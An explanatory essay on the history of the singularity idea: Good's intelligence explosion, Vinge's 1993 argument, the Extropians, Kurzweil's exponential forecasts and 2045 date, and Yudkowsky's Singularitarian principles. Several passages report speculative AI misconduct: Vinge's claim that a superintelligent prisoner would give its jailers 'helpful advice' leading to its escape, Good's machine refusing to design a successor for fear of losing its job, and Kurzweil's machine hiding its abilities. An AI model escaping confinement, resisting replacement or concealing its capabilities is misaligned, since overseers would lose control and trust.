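# Singularitarians, Kurzweil's Singularity and Their Critics

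## The words singularity, intelligence explosion and Singularitarian

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical future event in which greater-than-human intelligence, or very fast technical progress, transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he argues that information technology grows exponentially, that computers will pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and that people will merge with their machines. He dates the Singularity to 2045, according to a reference page on the online forum LessWrong.

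Some readers call this forecast an "intelligence explosion". The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965 for a different mechanism, in which each machine designs a better one. *The Singularitarian Principles*, by the American AI theorist Yudkowsky (2000), defines a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

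Well-informed people have mixed these up. The science journalist John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky warns on his website that the Singularity he works on has "little to do with Moore's Law", the best-known of the trends behind Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil's chapter makes the mistake easy, because he prints Good's argument as an epigraph to his own account and then lists self-improving machines as a few items among more than thirty principles.

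### Exponential growth and other basic terms

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double their cover of a lake every few days. If they cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 percent, six doublings bring the cover to 50 percent and the seventh fills the lake. Under linear growth, which adds the same amount each time, seven additions of the original size would bring the cover to about 6 percent.

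Moore's law is the chipmaker Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the rise in price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technologies doubles about every year.

Four more terms concern the machines themselves:

- The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, who counted a machine as thinking if it could answer typed questions the way a human being would.
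- Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.
- A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
- Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that makes the next AI better, over and over.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite value. For example, 1 divided by 0.1 is 10, 1 divided by 0.001 is 1,000, and the result grows without limit as the divisor shrinks toward zero. Physicists use the word for the center of a black hole. An exponential curve has no such point, since its value on any given date is finite. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates in his forecast stay finite, and that the "rupture" is how the change would appear to people with unenhanced brains.

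A feedback loop of self-improvement can behave differently from a steady trend, even when both start from the same doubling time. Yudkowsky (2001) gave an example in *Re: What is the singularity?*, a letter to a programmers' magazine that he reposted to a mailing list. In his example, computing speed doubles every two years, and then AI programs running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the programs work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits within that time. Yudkowsky described the speculation as half-serious, and no physical computer could follow the curve to its end.

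### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technology, though the evidence is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines. He gave no date for the conversation and put no quotation marks around the sentence, so the wording may be his own, although later writers often print it as von Neumann's.

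Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this text in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, and traces Good's idea back to 1959, several years before Good named it.

Good described an early version of the intelligence explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning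 far faster progress than any science had ever seen.

The classic statement is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine is a better designer than any human and can design a machine better than itself.
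3. The new machine is better again at design. The process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The second step depends on an assumption that Good does not state: since human designers could build the first machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. The step does not depend on Moore's law. Good also did not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and later tests of the argument depend largely on those two quantities.

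Good answered some objections of his day. A speaker on British television had said in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He also addressed the objection that the machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job, replying that it could then improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

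Good's monograph opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Half in jest, he put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but he added that the value might be negative. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good guessed in his 1962 essay that it would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, but neither prediction came true.

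### Vinge and the edge of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. He started from the problem that writers who extrapolate technology far enough must describe characters more intelligent than themselves, which they cannot do. Vinge compared this limit to the center of a black hole, where the known laws of physics no longer apply.

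He turned the idea into an argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
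- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady progress of hardware over the preceding decades. A critic had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

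Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would leave humans behind, and would go on to create more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. Vinge acknowledged that Good had described this runaway, but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

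Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban would only give that advantage to someone else. He also thought confinement was hopeless, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He called such a mind, human in kind but much faster, "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would be a difference in quality. To illustrate this, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

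Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. In that case, the hardware of the day fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design, and nothing would ever "wake up". Even if the hardware arrived, he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, which would delay self-aware machines until computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

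Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about fast progress, which on its own would bring only a glut of technical riches.

### The Extropians

In the 1990s the idea was taken up by the Extropians, a group of futurists who argued on an internet mailing list. They wanted to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The Observer (1995) described a subculture with its own greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), handshake and names. The group's leading thinker, Max More, was born Max O'Connor. Members constantly coined words. A glossary that More (2001) compiled includes "deathism", for attitudes that glorify or accept death, and proposes "a hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians.

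According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one member who went by Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian", and Yudkowsky later asked him for ownership of the word. By then Yudkowsky wanted some distance from the Extropians. In a 1996 message, he urged others to promote the Singularity and leave out the "cult phenomenon". The message survives in a reply by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a pseudonymous member of the list. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to pool time, money and influence toward the goal.

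People began to use "Singularity" more loosely in these years. More's glossary credits the word to Vinge but defines it as a huge acceleration of humanity's self-guided evolution, with AI as one cause alongside nanotechnology and neuroscience. Yudkowsky complained in his letter that people had begun to apply the word to any graph that shot upward. Some plotted Moore's law against an estimate of the brain's computing power and got the year 2035. He noted that people also confused Vinge's idea with a curve that world population had followed, which would reach infinity in 2029 but has nothing to do with intelligence.

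### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and two kinds of critic

Kurzweil, an inventor with a background in computing, had already predicted machines more intelligent than people in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Singularity Is Near* organizes his case around what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution, and technology as its continuation, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He uses "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they are an activist.

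Yudkowsky published his *Principles* on the first day of 2000. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded that July. In *The Plan to Singularity* he set 2010 as his project's target date for the Singularity, whereas Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a prediction based on trends. Yudkowsky later sorted the competing meanings of "singularity" into three schools, represented by Kurzweil, Vinge and Good.

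Critics fall roughly into two groups. Some deny that a machine can match the human mind. The best known are the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and Vinge granted in 1993 that if either was right, the Singularity might never come. Others accept that machines could in principle match the mind but deny that this will happen soon or fast. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding intelligence gets harder the further one goes, and others expect the exponential curves to flatten. If the curves do flatten, Kurzweil's predicted dates no longer hold. Good's three steps do not depend on a date and would apply equally to an ultraintelligent machine first built in 2200.

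## Kurzweil's view that technology accelerates along a predictable curve

Kurzweil claims that technological change has followed a regular curve since long before computers existed, and that anyone can extend it to estimate when machines will match the human brain. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has one chapter on this theory, one on the hardware needed to match the brain and one on the software.

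### Linear and exponential forecasts

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil distinguishes two ways of predicting the future. The "intuitive linear" view assumes that the recent pace of change will continue. On the "historical exponential" view, the pace itself will keep rising, as he thinks it always has. He explains the popularity of the linear view partly by noting that any short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so even careful forecasters judge how much will change in the next ten or fifty years by how much changed in the last.

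Kurzweil cites the human genome project as one example. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many doubted that anyone could transcribe all of it in fifteen years. At a constant speed the work would have taken ten thousand years, but if the output doubles every year, it is finished in the fourteenth. Skeptics made the same mistake about the internet in the mid-1980s, when it had only tens of thousands of nodes. The number was doubling every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand in a decade.

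Kurzweil also warns against expecting exponential growth to happen too quickly. Investors in the late 1990s saw that internet use was growing exponentially and bid up share prices as if the growth would be instantaneous. Prices crashed, but internet adoption rose smoothly through both the boom and the bust.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", or how fast people replace one basic technical approach with another, doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the first hundred will take only 25 calendar years. In a debate with a Nobel Prize winner who had said that self-replicating nanoscale devices were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current pace, but said that acceleration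 would cut this to 25.

Both figures follow if we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The pace doubles by 2010, so the first decade brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress. The next decade brings 10 × 4 = 40, and the first half of the third brings 5 × 8 = 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25 years. All ten decades bring 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk in San Francisco, Kurzweil (2005) gave a figure for 90 years that fits the same method.

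This way of counting overstates the total, because the pace would rise gradually within each decade. If the pace after t years is 2^(t/10), the progress made in T years is the area under that curve, which is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

| Period | Years of progress, each decade at its closing pace | Years of progress, continuous doubling | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 20 | 14 | about 20 |
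| 2000–2025 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 2000–2090 | 10,220 | about 7,400 | 10,000 |
| 2000–2100 | 20,460 | about 14,800 | 20,000 |

The correction reduces the total by between a quarter and a third, which makes little difference to a claim on this scale. By either method, the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings separate them. The total depends much more on how long the doubling lasts, since half of the 20,460 years of progress fall in the 2090s.

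Kurzweil also writes that twenty years of progress would take only fourteen calendar years from 2000, and the next twenty only seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, reads this as the start of a series in which the pace doubles at ever shorter intervals, and objects that such reasoning "veers into the absurd". If the intervals kept halving (14 + 7 + 3½ and so on), infinitely many would indeed fit before 2028. But if the pace doubles once a decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years, so the intervals shrink more and more slowly and progress never becomes infinite.

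### The law of accelerating returns

Nobody can measure a "year of progress" directly, so Kurzweil looks at the gaps between major events. One of his charts plots how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. He puts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step representing a tenfold increase, and the points lie near a straight line. To address the possible objection that he chose events to fit, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend with more scatter.

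In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay that contains much of the book's theory, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the trend to positive feedback from one stage of evolution to the next. DNA gave living things a record of what had worked, which made further evolution faster. Once the basic body plans of animals existed, evolution could work on organs such as the brain. Eventually a species with rational thought and thumbs began to make technology, and people use each generation of tools to build a better one. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers to design new ones.

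"Order" grows exponentially in this process. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, defines order as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for a living thing and profit for a program that trades shares. A bigger data file does not necessarily contain more order, and a theory that unites several complicated ones can increase order while reducing complexity.

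One objection is that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replies that evolution draws mainly on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that both are practically unlimited. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but expects that limit to become important only after the twenty-first century.

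Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about the book, compares technology to a gas to explain how he can predict its overall progress without claiming to predict individual inventions. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he argues, nobody can say which company or technical standard will win, but the overall power of information technology follows a smooth path. The analogy shows that unpredictable parts can make up a predictable whole, but not that technology is such a case. For that, he relies on the record, including more than forty graphs in the book.

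### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil agrees with skeptics that no single technology improves exponentially forever. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. At that stage, researchers and investors look for a replacement, which begins a new S-curve. Together, the successive S-curves form the exponential curve.

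Computing is his main case. In the 1950s engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller, until they could shrink them no further and still maintain the vacuum. By around 1960 transistors, which work in a completely different way, already had a strong market in portable radios, and they took over. Kurzweil counts five paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 United States census;
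2. machines built from relays, which are electrical switches with moving parts;
3. vacuum-tube computers, such as the one the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election;
4. machines built from separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches;
5. integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law applies.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, since chips are flat, unlike the brain. His argument depends on a successor being ready each time progress under a paradigm levels off. His evidence is that one was ready all four earlier times, and that the next technology is usually already in use in some niche.

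Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line on his logarithmic chart, but the points curved upward. The number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He calls this "double" exponential growth because the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

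In Kurzweil's account, the power of information technology doubles every year, while the paradigm-shift rate doubles every ten years. Yearly doubling multiplies power by about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. Kurzweil finds similar trends outside computing hardware. Wireless communication was doubling in power every 10 to 11 months in 2001, and scientists took fourteen years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus.

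Kurzweil says the second level of growth occurs because people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year.

### A simple model of the feedback

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the book's appendix, turns this account into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. The model makes two assumptions:

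- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = bV.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists. The solution is W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/(ab), and computing power doubles at the same rate.

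Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which grow exponentially themselves: N = N₀e^(gt). The growth of knowledge now depends on how many machines there are as well as on how powerful each one is, so dW/dt = bNV = abNW. The growth rate was the constant ab and is now abN, which rises as spending rises. If knowledge doubles every two years at one level of spending, it doubles every year once spending has doubled, and every six months once spending has doubled again. The solution is an exponential inside an exponential:

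W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The model yields the kind of curve that Kurzweil found in his data, but with far too strong an effect. It makes the growth rate proportional to spending. Spending on computers rose from a few projects to a trillion dollars a year, while the doubling time only fell from three years to one, which is a threefold rise in the growth rate. For his dates he uses a formula fitted directly to the machines he had plotted. With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it is:

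S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In this formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over two in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations usually multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design that each double speed together make a machine four times as fast. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the same two variables but let each addition to knowledge multiply computing power, so that V = e^W. Human researchers working at a steady pace then produce an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W, and W reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky's half-serious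 example, in which the doubling times halve, has the same form.

Kurzweil works through several equations of this kind in the appendix. Even dW/dt = W² leads to a true mathematical singularity. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends to date fit a double exponential. He prefers a milder addition, a network effect in which the value of a network with n members grows as n × log n, which again produces a double exponential. So the smoothness of his curve comes from his choice of equation, which he bases on fit to data from a period when people still did most of the designing.

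### The brain's computing power and its software

To predict when machines will reach human level, Kurzweil estimates how many calculations per second the brain performs. In his 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In the book he uses 10¹⁶, which he considers enough to reproduce the function of every brain region. A simulation that captured the important behavior of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹.

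A thousandfold disagreement makes a difference of only about eight years, because the curve is exponential. On the fitted formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ in about 2031. In his questions and answers, Kurzweil gives a slightly earlier date of 2020 for the lower figure, with supercomputers reaching it around 2010.

Kurzweil argues that a mind needs software as well as hardware, and that the software will come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out its methods by examining it in detail. His 2001 essay describes several ways to do this. Researchers could freeze the brain of someone who has just died and examine it in very thin slices. Scanners outside the skull could eventually resolve single connections in a living brain. The most thorough method would send billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, through the brain's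 capillaries to record everything from close by. He expected that technology by 2030.

By Kurzweil's account in 2005, efforts to model the brain were well under way. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was building a simulation of about 10,000 neurons of the cortex, with tens of millions of connections. Kurzweil considered the mid-2020s a conservative estimate for effective models of the whole brain.

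Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods, especially its ability to recognize patterns, and add them to existing AI techniques, rather than just copy one person's brain into a computer. The resulting machines would combine human abilities with computers' advantages, such as speed, exact memory and the sharing of skills. For example, Kurzweil's company spent years training one research computer to recognize speech, but any other computer could then load the trained patterns in seconds. A person who learns French cannot pass it on that way. With both the hardware and software in place, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

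AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a research group's reconstruction of the argument, finds that Kurzweil gives reasons to think knowledge of the brain is growing fast but does not measure that growth in years or compare it with the growth of hardware. The argument therefore does not show that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Sharper brain scans also do not amount to better understanding, and Kurzweil's case requires understanding to improve soon after the scans do.

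### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil places the Singularity some sixteen years after machines pass the Turing test, and he gets the date from quantities of hardware. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
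3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. Every year, people will therefore build about as much computing power as the whole human race has in its heads.
4. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new machines will then have a billion times the power of all human brains, and he sets the date at 2045.

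AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should wait until machines exceed humanity by a factor of a billion, when they would already equal it in the early 2030s. The group suggests the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware built in a year rather than the total in use, though this makes little difference if machines last only a few years.

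The numbers also differ from the curve in the book's appendix. On that curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second as early as 2026, but 10²⁶ only around 2049. That growth takes about 23 years on the curve and roughly half as long in the calculation of the date. The final date shifts by four years as a result, which is small for a forecast of this kind. The choice of a billion as the threshold matters more. A threshold of parity with human brains would put the Singularity more than ten years earlier, and the equations give no basis for choosing between the two.

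### Machines that improve their own design

Kurzweil's forecast includes machines that design better machines. He writes in *The Six Epochs* that once machines can do engineering as people do, they will be able to access and change their own source code. He expects each round of improvement to be faster than the last, and people without enhancements to be unable to follow. In the questions and answers, he says the Singularity will be marked by the point when technical progress outruns unenhanced human intelligence.

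Kurzweil uses the redesign cycle to answer critics who objected that technical change cannot keep accelerating, since it would become too fast for the people who have to produce it. He agrees that human thought would be a bottleneck but argues that machines will take over the work, so that "the shift from biological to nonbiological intelligence will enable the trend to continue". He imagines 1,000 scientists who are each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and think 1,000 times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use part of it to make themselves more intelligent still. If they thought a million times faster than today's scientists, they could do about a century of thinking in an hour.

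Good thought the first machine to surpass human designers would start a new process, whereas Kurzweil thinks the feedback has been running since the beginning of evolution and that self-improving machines are its next stage. In the model in his appendix, computers contribute to the growth of knowledge from the start. The fitted formula uses the same constants from 1900 to 2049, so nothing in it changes in 2029, when he expects machines to reach human level. He says the formula for continued acceleration predicts exactly this faster and faster self-improvement.

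Kurzweil (2005) also holds that the acceleration has an end. In the book's epilogue, he estimates that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Some physical theories allow more, perhaps 10¹²⁰, but he stresses that all these limits are finite.

### The six epochs and the merger with machines

Kurzweil places the coming decades in a six-epoch history of the universe, in which each epoch builds on the information processing of the one before.

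| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganizes matter to compute as efficiently as physics allows. How long this takes depends on whether anything can travel faster than light, which Kurzweil considers highly speculative but does not rule out.

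Kurzweil expects the merger to come through three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mainly means human-level AI. Genetics would slow aging and overcome most major diseases in the 2010s. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s and replace parts of the body with better ones. One of his examples is the respirocyte, a robotic red blood cell designed by the nanotechnology theorist Rob Freitas. Someone who replaced a tenth of their red blood cells with respirocytes could, in theory, sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing.

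Nanobots in the brain could block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and substitute those of a virtual world. They could also connect brains to one another and add artificial connections to the hundred trillion natural ones. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while Kurzweil expects the artificial part to at least double in power every year. An implant with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would equal the brain after ten doublings and exceed it a thousandfold after twenty. He therefore expected human thought to become mostly nonbiological in the 2030s.

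Even so, Kurzweil insists that civilization "will remain human", because the new intelligence will come out of human civilization and derive from human biology. He defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. On that definition, a machine can be human without being biological. Someone who considers a living body essential to being human could accept every date in the forecast and still conclude that humanity was ending. Kurzweil expects people who decline enhancement to live among superhuman intelligences, which will look after them using only a trivial part of their powers.

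Kurzweil does not think a good outcome is certain. The tools that cure disease could also let a terrorist build a virus that spreads easily and kills after a long incubation. He opposes giving up the technologies, since that would drive the work underground, and recommends spending more on defenses.

### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the main structure of his argument. He still bases his forecast on the law of accelerating returns, and he still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. He also keeps the six epochs, with humanity in the fourth and the fifth beginning when a machine passes the Turing test. Kurzweil adds that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a computer. By then,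 he argues, AI will be far beyond the best humans in most fields.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that information technology doubled in power about every year, but in 2024 he gave a slower rate, with the price-performance of computing doubling about every sixteen months. He reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 262,000. His new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he had emphasized that his line curved upward. He nevertheless writes that events have "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

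The merger of people and machines has also become more central to Kurzweil's account. In the 2005 questions and answers, he called it "just the precursor" of the Singularity, which would arrive when progress became too fast to follow. In the 2024 book, he uses "Singularity" for the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". He expects technology to connect the cloud to the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, during the 2030s. The artificial part of a mind would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds millions of times over. Kurzweil concludes that AI will extend people rather than compete with them, though he warns that many workers will suffer from automation and that a bad transition could threaten human survival.

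## The Singularitarian view that greater-than-human intelligence is worth working for

Kurzweil bases his dates on trends that he expects to continue regardless of what any one person does. The people who called themselves Singularitarians in 2000 and 2001 thought that the date of the Singularity, and perhaps humanity's survival, depended on what a small number of people chose to work on. Yudkowsky wrote two of their main documents, the *Principles* and *The Plan to Singularity*, and Gordon Worley edited a third, the *Singularitarian FAQ*.

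### From "believer in" to "advocate of"

Mark Plus, an Extropian whose real name was Mark Potts, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology), gives his definition as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky quotes this definition slightly differently, as someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. Under either version, believing in or advocating the idea is enough to make someone a Singularitarian.

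Yudkowsky redefined "Singularitarian" by taking "-arian" to mean "advocate of" instead of "believer in", and "Singularity" to mean the event itself instead of the idea of it. Under his definition, a Singularitarian must therefore both approve of creating greater-than-human intelligence and work toward it.

Yudkowsky defended the emphasis on the event in September 2000, after the writer Damien Broderick suggested on a mailing list that the proper name for Singularitarians would be "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity was not about the people who invented or promoted it, and that nobody should care what he or Vinge thought unless it happened to be true.

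The definition allows for many kinds of supporter. A Singularitarian may want only one particular kind of Singularity, regard it as merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. Yudkowsky even accepts people who use "Singularity" to mean drastic change from faster technical progress. In an early draft, he tried to make every principle an absolute test that would work even for a Singularitarian AI, but most then needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He labeled the four that remained "definitional". Another five describe what Singularitarians tend to think, and a person can reject them and still be a Singularitarian.

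### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity requires a person to have some picture of what will happen, but no particular one. Yudkowsky thought that disagreements about the picture should hardly affect what people did. In his view, someone who expects rapid economic progress to end poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become computers. But he thought the picture does affect character, because people who try to imagine a supremely rational mind begin to reshape themselves to resemble it. The principle is a weak test of membership because it excludes only people who have no picture of the Singularity at all.

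The principle of activism excludes far more people, including everyone who merely expects the Singularity. On Yudkowsky's sliding scale, someone who helps when an opportunity comes along meets the principle to 25 percent, someone who looks for opportunities to 50 percent, and someone who makes full-scale plans and creates opportunities to 80 percent. The scale measures the will and dedication that are usually behind such behavior, because talent and circumstances also affect what a person can do. Someone can therefore be a Singularitarian while still waiting for something to do. This makes the principle hard to apply to other people, since an outsider cannot easily tell a willing person with no task from someone who merely expects the Singularity.

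Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. Greater-than-human intelligence must involve better hardware, so a brilliant new philosophy of life does not count. The principle excludes anyone who would rely on ritual or moral destiny to bring about the Singularity, but not religious people who keep their beliefs out of the engineering. Someone who thinks the Singularity will trigger Armageddon can be a Singularitarian, but someone whose real aim is Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky wanted to be strict about this because he expected publicity to attract "loonies".

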